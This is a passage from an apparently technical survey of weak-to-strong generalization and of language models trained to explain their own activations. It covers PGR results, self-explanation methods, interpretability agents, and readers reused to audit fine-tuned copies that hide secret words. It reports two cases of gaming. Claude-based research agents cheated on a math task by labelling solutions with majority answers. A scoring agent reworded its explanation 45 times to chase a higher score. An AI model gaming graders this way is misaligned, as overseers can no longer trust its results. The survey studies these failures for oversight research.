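A copy of the subject already has the subject's concepts, but it has to learn from examples how to describe an activation in words. When the subject is the most capable model available, those examples have to come from people or a weaker model, and they will include mistakes. Training on them is worthwhile only if a strong model can learn the task without also learning the mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI found that strong models often do this on ordinary tasks, though the benefit varied widely.

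### The 2023 experiments

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies how people could supervise models much smarter than themselves. The researchers had no such models, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisors. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. To set a ceiling for the large model's performance, they also fine-tuned it on correct labels.

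The large model could have learned to reproduce the small one's answers, errors included, since that is what the training rewarded. It usually did better than that, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. They measured it as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labeled 56.6 percent of the test photographs correctly. A much stronger vision model reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. The stronger model's original training used no labels, so training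 on AlexNet's labels must have drawn on knowledge the model already had in another form.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were to answer 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language and common sense, solve chess puzzles, and predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer (reward modeling).

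| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more for narrow gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
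| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without labels, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence loss rewards the student for keeping its own answer. The training target combines the weak label with the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no, which has a weight of up to three quarters for the largest students. The loss helped most when the student was much more capable than its weak supervisor and did slight harm when the gap was narrow. The rounding relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which makes sense for a balanced set of questions but has no obvious equivalent for a sentence describing a feature.

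Chess is the least reassuring of the three tasks. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same model with no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on weak labels can make a model worse.

### Agents find better methods

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on a chatbot preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

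Several of the agents' methods used the strong model's internals to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a direction in the strong model's activations that gave consistent answers when the two responses swapped places. It gave more weight to examples where this direction agreed with the weak label. Another kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model grouped them.

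It is less clear how well these methods carry over to new problems. The best method also worked for checking math and code. Another worked on math but failed on code, where it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

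The agents also cheated. On the math task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could label solutions without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an April entry in its AI incidents and hazards monitor, highlights this kind of behavior.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a grader that held the true labels and returned a PGR. Nobody can build that grader for explanations unless they already know what the features mean. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution found on problems that can be graded would also work on ones that can't, but the failures on code and on Sonnet give reason to doubt this.

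Theorists are also trying to explain why the effect occurs. Two papers from May 2026, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, focus on what the strong model had learned before training on any weak labels.

### From labels to explanations

Applying the same recipe to explanations would start with a set of features from a strong subject. A weaker explainer would read the texts that activate each feature and write a label. Researchers would then fine-tune a copy of the subject to produce each label when they insert that feature's direction into the copy's input. On features held out of training, they would score the weak explainer's labels and the copy's explanations with the same test. To measure the ceiling, they would fine-tune another copy on correct labels.

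Suppose the weak explainer's labels score 0.40, the trained copy scores 0.52, and the ceiling is 0.60. The PGR is (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40), or 0.6. These scores are averages, so a PGR that looks successful could hide a failure on the features that matter most. The invented figures below give those averages.

| Features | Share | Weak explainer | Trained copy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
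| Easy | 80% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Here the copy avoids the weak explainer's careless mistakes but has learned nothing about the features it was supposed to help with. Burns and colleagues found something similar in one of their chess experiments. Models trained only on correct solutions to easy puzzles did about as well on the hardest puzzles as untrained models, or slightly worse. This doesn't always happen, as large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the full range of difficulty.

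The recipe also gives the copy an advantage that the student didn't have in OpenAI's original experiments, where supervisor and student were given the same question. Here the weak explainer gets sample texts, while the copy gets the direction itself, which may contain information that the texts don't reveal. The copy could therefore be more accurate than its labels because it had better evidence, without any weak-to-strong generalization. This wouldn't matter to an auditor, but it makes a high PGR harder to interpret.

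### A model that beat its labels, slightly

The closest existing experiments train a model on automatic labels for its own features and compare its explanations with those labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, discussed earlier, used its simulator to score both. On held-out features, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of itself scored 45.1 out of 100 (standard error 0.7), and Neuronpedia's labels scored 43.3 (standard error 0.8).

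The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the labels. They read 100 of the trained model's answers that a judge had marked as completely unlike the label, and blamed a poor label in about 44 percent of cases and a mistake by the trained model in about 28 percent. The rest came from errors by the judge and from features that fire too rarely to characterize. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Its label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained model described phrases that express a comparison or contrast. The model had presumably learned to read directions like this one from other features with better labels.

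This is a real improvement on the training labels, but those labels were probably not weak. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Neuronpedia's default explanations for a smaller set of features from the same Llama model, and reports that GPT-4o-mini wrote them. It seems likely that GPT-4o-mini also wrote the labels in this experiment. Although it is a small commercial model, it is more capable than Llama 3.1 8B on most general benchmarks, so the explainer would have been stronger than the subject, as is usual.

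Training on the labels wasn't enough by itself to beat them, either. Qwen3 8B and Llama's own instruction-tuned version learned from the same labels and scored below them. Qwen also needed far more data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama reached 80 percent of its final score at explaining itself, while Qwen reached 24 percent of its own, lower final score. Llama seems to have needed the labels mainly to learn how to express what it could already read, which is what weak-to-strong training relies on.

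One complication is that the researchers had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may work better with explanations in that style. A model trained on thousands of labels probably produces explanations more typical of the style than any single label. Another complication is that the ceiling is unknown, because nobody had correct labels to train on. The gain of 1.8 points would be a PGR of 0.11 if the ceiling were 60 and 0.38 if it were 48.

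### Teaching the form of an answer

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found a larger gain while training much less. They left the subject unchanged and trained only an adapter that prepares a feature's direction, *h*, before it goes into the subject's prompt. The simplest useful version is

f(h) = αh + b

where *α* is a single number and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B that makes 4,097 trainable numbers, in a model with eight billion. On Llama 3.3 70B, texts written to fit the adapter's explanations activated the feature 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for texts written to fit the labels used to train it.

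Results for the 8B model suggest that some of that kind of gain comes from keeping the best of several attempts. On one set of features, the best adapter scored 59.2 percent and the labels 50.8, but each adapter had six attempts per feature, and the researchers kept the best. When they added five paraphrases of each label and again kept the best, the labels' score rose to 56.1, closing nearly two thirds of the gap. On detection, the best adapter only tied with the labels, at 0.722. The adapters' explanations seem to have been better for producing an example that fires the feature than for recognizing all the cases where it fires.

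The constant *b* accounted for about 85 percent of the total improvement in predicting labels. Because it is the same for every feature, it can't encode what any particular one means. It probably sets the form of the subject's answer, while the subject gets the content from the direction. This helps when only weak labels are available, because mediocre labels can still show what form an answer should take. A small adapter also has little capacity to memorize individual labeling mistakes. An adapter with 16.8 million parameters fitted its training labels very closely but did worse on new features than one with about half a million.

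The 70B result would be evidence of weak-to-strong generalization if the model that labeled those features was weaker than Llama 3.3 70B. We can't infer that it was weaker from the size of the gain, because Llama 3.1 8B also beat labels that probably came from a stronger model.

### When most of the labels are bad

Before training on Neuronpedia's labels, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 features of Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern in common. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5 percent of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. They then had another language model, Qwen3 30B, filter the labels for quality, and fine-tuned Gemma models of three sizes on those that passed. They call the method SAEVerbalizer.

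After the 27B model was trained on 48,000 filtered labels from one layer, its explanations of new features agreed with those features' labels 52 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the test set. Training on just 1,500 labels produced most of this gain, raising agreement from under 3 percent without training to between 36 and 74 percent.

Larger models also agreed with their labels more often. With 12,000 labels each, the best figures on the broadest test set were 48 percent for the 27B model and 20 percent for the 1B model. A stronger model may learn more from the same number of examples. However, when the researchers used an adapter to have the 27B model explain the 1B model's features, agreement was 18.2 percent, barely above the 17.6 percent for the 1B model explaining its own features at that layer. The 1B model's features may simply be harder to describe, or the adapter may have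 lost part of their meaning.

Agreement with the labels can't show whether a model's explanations are better than the labels, because a better explanation can only count as a match or a miss. The researchers give some examples where the trained model looks more precise. For a feature that fires on the word "forever", the label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model wrote "forever". But the researchers selected these examples, so it's unclear how common such cases are.

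When the subject is very capable, filtering might also remove all the difficult features from the training set. The filter keeps a feature if a judge can see what its examples have in common and finds that the label fits. A weak judge would discard features whose pattern it couldn't see, along with those that have no pattern. The test features passed the same filter, so the scores wouldn't show that difficult features were missing.

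### Letting the subject correct the labels

He and colleagues started with Neuronpedia's labels and improved on them with measurements from the subject model. They first fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of each subject on the labels. For features outside that training set, they sampled several explanations, had another model write texts to fit each one, and ran the texts through the subject. The explanation whose texts activated the feature most strongly became the preferred answer, and a plausible one that did clearly worse became the rejected answer. They trained the model to make preferred explanations more likely and rejected ones less likely, then repeated the process with the improved model.

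The table shows scores out of 100 for how reliably explanations from each source led to texts that activated the feature. It covers one of the two layers tested in each subject model.

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini (the training labels) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained version of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
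| Gemma 2 27B | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |

By this measure, models of 8 to 27 billion parameters trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels explained themselves better than GPT-5 explained them. For one feature, the training label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. The trained model's explanation named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text about those activated the feature very strongly.

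However, the measure is close to what the training rewarded, and the advantage was smaller on a test of how well explanations capture the inputs that activate a feature. On that test, the trained Gemma 2 9B scored 77.3 to GPT-5's 77.0 on one layer and 84.3 to GPT-5's 86.3 on the other. The reward also counts only the highest activation that an explanation's texts produce. The explanation "Paris" would get full reward for a feature that responds to every capital city, so the training doesn't directly penalize explanations that are too narrow.

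### Random errors and shared blind spots

All these results are consistent with the trained model averaging out errors in its labels. Suppose a weak explainer labels 101 features that each respond to forced wins in chess. If each label has an independent 60 percent chance of being right, there is about a 98 percent chance that most are right, and a model that learns the common pattern will usually learn the right one. But if the explainer writes "attacking the king" for all 101, the labels agree perfectly and the training data contains no evidence that they are wrong.

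Burns and colleagues used a set of science questions to test how different kinds of label error affect the student. Students became far more accurate than their labels when the errors were made by flipping correct labels at random. They hardly improved on equally accurate labels from a supervisor whose errors they could imitate exactly. In an extreme version of this test, on their language tasks, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to each question so that the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

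In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, though all students copied some. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language questions, but finding that point requires true labels.

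Burns and colleagues also warned that imitation may be a bigger problem for future models, because a model trained on human writing has a great deal of practice at predicting people, while the students in their experiments had no particular practice at predicting a small model's answers. Explanations may be especially easy to imitate. Automatic labels are full of stock phrases such as "references to" and "terms related to", and a strong language model is very good at continuing in a given style. After training on thousands of such labels, it could learn to answer with a broad theme even for a feature it could describe exactly.

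Pepper and colleagues' small adapter might not prevent this. It is too small to learn errors that affect one label at a time, but *b* captures whatever all the labels have in common, including a shared tendency toward vague themes. The student would then describe what a weaker observer would believe, like the reporter in the vault example.

### A ceiling nobody can measure

To find out how serious this is, researchers would need a PGR for hard features, which requires a copy trained on correct labels. They could get correct labels for features that a chess engine or a running program can check, but not for a feature that represents signs of toxicity no chemist has noticed. They could measure the PGR on checkable features and assume it holds for the others, but the hard-and-easy example above shows how wrong that assumption could be.

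A weak scorer can also make successful training look like a failure. In the earlier chess example, the weak scorer gave the correct description 0.20 and the shallow one 0.31. If the weak explainer gave the shallow description and the trained copy gave the correct one, researchers would see the score fall from 0.31 to 0.20 and conclude that the training had failed. If they had correct labels, they could discover the mistake by training another copy on those. That copy would also score 0.20, and a ceiling below the weak explainer's score is a clear sign that the test is flawed.

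### Using labels only as a start

One reply to these objections is to stop using labels once the model has learned to produce readable explanations, as the natural language autoencoders described earlier do. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 began training on summaries by the previous model, Opus 4.5. Reconstruction improved greatly after training stopped using the summaries, so they did not limit how much information the explanations could carry. Training also did not require a scorer that understood the explanations.

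Training on reconstruction allows a model's explanations to become better than the weak labels it started from, but doesn't necessarily remove the labels' errors. The autoencoder that Denamganaï described began with deliberately false summaries and still made almost no plausible claims at the end of its training. A weak explainer's errors would be much milder, but a consistent error, such as calling every forced win an attack on the king, could also survive training.

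The method of He and colleagues is better able to catch such a mistake, because it tests the meaning of the words. If a feature responds to forced wins, texts about quiet forced wins should activate it and texts about failed attacks on the king shouldn't. But a model has to write those texts, and one that plays chess badly would mostly produce attacks that happen to win, which fit both descriptions. It would rarely construct the quiet win that could distinguish them.

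## Tools, agents and reused readers for a weaker explainer

An explainer that can't think of the right test can sometimes get help from a search, an experiment on the subject model, or a reader already trained for an earlier model. None of these requires a more capable explainer. They address different causes of a low score. The explainer may have missed a pattern, the feature may have no short description, or the scorer may be unable to apply a correct description.

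### Revising an explanation after a failed test

An explanation that is too broad still fits all the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, so those texts give an explainer no reason to narrow it. Bills and colleagues found this fault in many of their explanations. Scores rose when they had GPT-4 revise the explanations after testing counterexamples, though OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the gain. Revision addresses patterns the explainer missed. It worked here with an explainer that was far stronger than the subject model, GPT-2, and could think of useful counterexamples.

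Counterexamples can also come from a search. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it. These near misses expose overly broad explanations better than random text does. The researchers also write each explanation as a set of components, which helps when a feature has several meanings that no single phrase describes, and refine it through a branching series of revisions. Both changes improved the explanations.

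For a weak explainer, the search is probably the more useful idea. If a feature represents forced wins in chess, a search could find two nearly identical positions, only one of which activates the feature, and no model would need to understand either position. The explainer would then have evidence against a label like "attacking the king", which fits both positions. It might still not find the right label, because it lacks the skill to see why one position wins.

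These tests can also show that a label overstates what the subject is doing. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't, but this also picks up stock phrases that tend to accompany reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue mathematically that SAEs may capture such stable cues more readily than the more varied content of the reasoning. To test for this, they insert tokens into text to see whether the feature fires, and have a language model look for counterexamples. Inserting tokens doesn't require understanding the reasoning, so a weak explainer could run that part of the test on a strong subject.

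### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an early interpretability agent that used GPT-4V to study neurons in image models. It generated and edited pictures and measured how the neurons responded. On artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

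Later studies compared agents with explainers that are given the evidence only once. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and a LessWrong post by Parkhamchuk and Payne used agents to explain SAE features. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to explain the parts of circuits. Every agent was far more capable than its subject models.

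| Study | Agent | Subjects | Agent compared with a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B, GPT-OSS 20B | Better |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 2 2B | About equal |
| Haklay and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Two sizes of GPT-2, Pythia 160M, LLaMA 7B | About equal |

In SAGE, GPT-5 starts with several explanations of a feature, writes sentences to test them, and uses the measured activations to accept, reject or refine each explanation. For one Qwen feature, the single-pass explanation was negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

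Han and colleagues tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Among sentences written from an explanation, the share that strongly activated the feature rose on average from 0.30 to 0.59. The average correlation between predicted and real activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain was on the test that most resembles what the agent does.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 explanations from EleutherAI's Delphi by hand and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature seemed to be about predicting the next token, two were false, and three were unclear or too long. They built their agent to fix these faults. It could write test sentences, strengthen the feature and score its own drafts. On 27 features, the agent's explanations averaged 81.6 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for Delphi's and 67.6 percent for those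 of human experts.

The human explanations may have been the most accurate. The experts explained one feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their explanation scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent. The experts had looked at weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, and the qualifications they added seem to have made their explanations harder for the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many of the features have no clean description, which would limit any method's score.

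Giving the agent access to the scorer also distorted its work. On one feature, it reworded its explanation 45 times, trying for a 2 percent gain in score, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used the tool for strengthening features, because describing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the one with the highest score beat both Delphi and the agent. Selecting explanations by score carries this danger, which appeared here even though the scorer was far more capable than the subject.

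These results are compatible with SAGE's. Experiments make an explanation more precise, which helps a model write sentences that activate the feature. That precision may not help much when a scorer only has to tell texts typical of the feature from unrelated ones.

### When the agent already knows the answer

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent components of six circuits that other researchers had already explained. Most of these components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations matched the published ones about as often as explanations the same model wrote from a fixed set of results, with GPT-5 judging the matches.

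Matching published work was a poor test of the agent's explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads in one GPT-2 circuit and their functions from memory, and for another circuit it guessed a mechanism close to the published one. To check whether the agent used its experimental results, the researchers mixed scrambled data into them. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the data was scrambled, so memory can't explain all of the agent's accuracy. Some published explanations were also doubtful. One study had described a head in Pythia as attending to the previous token, but in 150 texts that token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

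An older explainer can't have memorized research on a newer model, so an agent's success on GPT-2 may overstate how well it would do on a new subject, even without any difference in capability.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answers. One set of weights in an attention head determines where it looks, and another determines what it copies from there. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the subject's output. The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

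distance = ½ (√D(where) + √D(what))

Each *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the subject's next-token probabilities before and after a swap. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head behaves more like another group than its own. Across five tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

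This test doesn't require a scorer to understand the explanation, so it could be used on a subject of any ability. However, it checks only which heads belong together. An agent could correctly group all the heads that detect forced wins but mislabel them "attacking the king" heads without lowering its score.

Experiments mainly help an agent find patterns it missed, but a weak agent will still miss some however many experiments it runs. Tools can make up for some of its gaps in ability. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, Delphi explained a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" as detecting "short substrings", because current models are bad at spotting patterns in letters. A few lines of code that counted final letters would probably have found the pattern. A chess engine could similarly identify forced wins, but someone would first have to suspect that the feature was related to winning.

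### Explaining later features through earlier ones

One of the GPT-2 circuits shows how an explanation can proceed in small steps. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Some early attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Later heads turn attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the name that remains. The last group's job is easy to describe once the earlier heads have been explained.

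People worked out that circuit. Haklay and colleagues had their agent analyze each head independently and group the heads afterward, so their study doesn't show whether an agent does better when it builds on earlier explanations.

Working layer by layer could help with all three causes of a low score. The explainer has a smaller pattern to find, the description can be shorter (as in the toy network of "and" and "or" neurons), and the scorer's job is easier. For example, the explainer might say that feature C fires when features A and B are both active. A weak explainer could find such a rule in a subject it barely understands, and a program can check the rule against recorded activations, without a language model judging whether any text fits. If A and B are both active at 50 tokens, and C is active at 45 of those and at five others, the rule is right 90 percent of the time when it predicts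 that C will fire, and it catches 90 percent of C's activations.

But an accurate rule isn't always informative. A forced-win feature might depend on dozens of earlier features, and an auditor could have the exact formula without realizing that it detects forced wins. Errors in the labels of the earlier features would also carry over.

Explainers can also criticize one another's work. SAGE has a reviewer that examines the evidence for each explanation and can request more tests. But GPT-5 is both the explainer and the reviewer, and Han and colleagues didn't measure how much the reviewer contributes.

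A debate would go further. Two explainers would defend rival explanations, and each would look for a text that the other's explanation gets wrong. Measuring the subject's activation would show whether the feature fires on that text, but the judge would still have to decide whether the text fits each explanation. In the chess example, this means deciding whether a quiet position is a forced win. A debater could make this easier by showing the winning moves, since following a line of play takes less skill than finding it. But if both debaters were weak players, they might never propose "forced wins" as an explanation.

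### Reusing a reader on fine-tuned copies

Researchers could avoid training a new reader for every model update by reusing one trained on an earlier version. The older reader may also be safer, because it can't have learned to ignore something that only the newer version hides. Bersia and Gaintseva's readers seemed to have learned to ignore what their models hid.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the natural language autoencoder (NLA) readers for four open models and applied them unchanged to 12 fine-tuned copies of those models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. When copies of the same model processed identical text, the secret word of the copy being read appeared at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another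 copy's word appeared at no more than 2.8 percent, so the readers must have been responding to differences in the activations.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the same NLAs could rebuild the activations of 20 secret-word copies of each model. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation *h*:

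shift = (mean squared difference between *h* in the copy and *h* in the original) / (variance of the original's activations)

A shift of 0 means the activation hasn't changed. A shift of 1 is about as large as the usual spread of the original model's activations across ordinary prompts. The table gives the median shift on prompts about the secret word, and the change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compared with the original model.

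| Model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for Llama, the largest model. Llama's activations also moved the furthest, and its NLA lost more accuracy for each unit of shift, so size may not be the reason. Llama's NLA had started from the highest FVE, so it still reconstructed the copies about as well as Qwen's NLA reconstructed the original Qwen. The researchers divided all errors by the original model's variance, so a copy whose activations vary less could get a higher FVE for that reason alone. The gains for Qwen therefore don't necessarily mean that its NLA described the copies better than it described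 the original.

An auditor can also subtract the original model's activation from the copy's and have the reader describe the difference, to focus on what fine-tuning changed. This revealed the secret word for most of the copies. Training the reader further on such differences helped more for Qwen than for Gemma 12B. On copies held out of training, the share of explanations that named the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma 12B.

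Recovering a broader change was harder. Audits based on the NLA scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 on three copies of Qwen trained to give harmful advice. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, and a method that needs no trained reader scored 3.55.

Reused readers help with patterns that an explainer would miss in text. They can write a paragraph instead of a short label, and training them doesn't require a scorer that understands the explanations. But good reconstruction doesn't show that a particular claim in the explanation is true.

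### From one generation to the next

All of those copies had only light fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, many of them code. The original NLA reconstructed its activations too poorly to be usable. A new generation of models may differ even more, especially if its developers train it from scratch. Its activations might have a different length, and then the old reader couldn't accept them without an adapter.

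Meng and colleagues' adapter suggests how a reader might be reused on a model of a different size. They fitted a matrix on ordinary text, without labeled features, to convert one model's activations into the other's. With this matrix, a 27B reader's explanations of features from a 4B model agreed with existing labels 32 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the test set. A reader trained on the 4B model's own features agreed 38 to 56 percent of the time. The conversion was useful but imperfect, and the reader was larger than the model it explained.

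Using an old reader on a stronger new model adds a problem that follows from how the matrix is fitted. Let *x* be the new model's activation and *y* the old model's activation on the same text. Fitting chooses the matrix *W* and the constant *b* that minimize

E‖Wx + b − y‖²

Suppose the new model has a feature, with direction *d*, that the old model lacks and that varies independently of everything else in *x* and *y*. Knowing whether this feature is active doesn't help predict *y*, so the best-fitting matrix removes it, giving *Wd* = 0. The old reader then receives no information about the feature.

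In practice, the fit would be imperfect and *Wd* would be small instead of exactly zero. Meng and colleagues' method rescales each converted direction to a standard strength, so the reader would receive this meaningless remainder at full strength and would probably describe it fluently. If the new feature correlates with one the old model represents, the matrix could convert the new feature into the old one. For example, it might convert a forced-win feature into a feature for an attack on the king.

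Fitting the adapter to accurate descriptions of the new model's features would avoid this flaw, but researchers would first need those descriptions. Reuse therefore looks most promising between versions that share most of their concepts, and researchers could use the measured shift and FVE to detect when two versions differ too much. But an average over ordinary text could easily hide a few new concepts.

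### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Another way to save effort is to explain a weaker model and apply the explanation to a stronger one. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input affects a model's answer. Both methods alter each input about a thousand times, record the model's answers, and fit a simple formula that gives each part a weight. Explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100. Liu and colleagues instead send the queries to a small open model, called a proxy.

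They check that the two models are similar enough before trusting the result. Fidelity is how often the simple formula predicts the expensive model's answers on altered inputs. For a sample of inputs, they compute

d = fidelity of the proxy's explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of the direct explanation

and accept the proxy for a task if they can be 99 percent confident that the average *d* is above zero. After that, they use the proxy's explanation for an input only if both models give the same answer to it. Otherwise they pay to explain the expensive model directly. The proxy's explanations were over 90 percent as faithful as direct ones, and the whole procedure cost about 11 percent as much.

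The savings were smaller on harder tasks. For GPT-4o, the best local proxies cut the cost of LIME explanations by a factor of 14 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, but by a factor of only 5.6 on exam questions. More frequent disagreement between the models on exam questions would explain at least part of the difference. Liu and colleagues expect proxies to match less well on complex reasoning too.

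A proxy therefore stops being useful where the stronger model does something the weaker one can't. An auditor most needs explanations in those cases, but the procedure then requires going back to the expensive model.

Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Both might rate a chess position as winning for White, one because of an attack on the king and the other because it has calculated a forced win. The answer check would miss this difference, and the fidelity check might too, because it covers only the average. Suppose direct explanations are equally faithful on all 100 inputs, and the proxy's explanations are 95 percent as faithful on 95 of them but only 30 percent as faithful on the other five. The average is still 91.75 percent, above the required 90.

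Proxies mainly address cost. Researchers can measure a proxy's fidelity without a scorer that understands the explanation, but the proxy can't reveal a pattern that only the stronger model uses. The explanations also cover only which parts of an input matter, not what a feature inside the model represents. When a proxy fails, Liu and colleagues can query the expensive model another thousand times. A researcher labeling the features of the most capable model has no such fallback, because it would require a more capable explainer and none exists.
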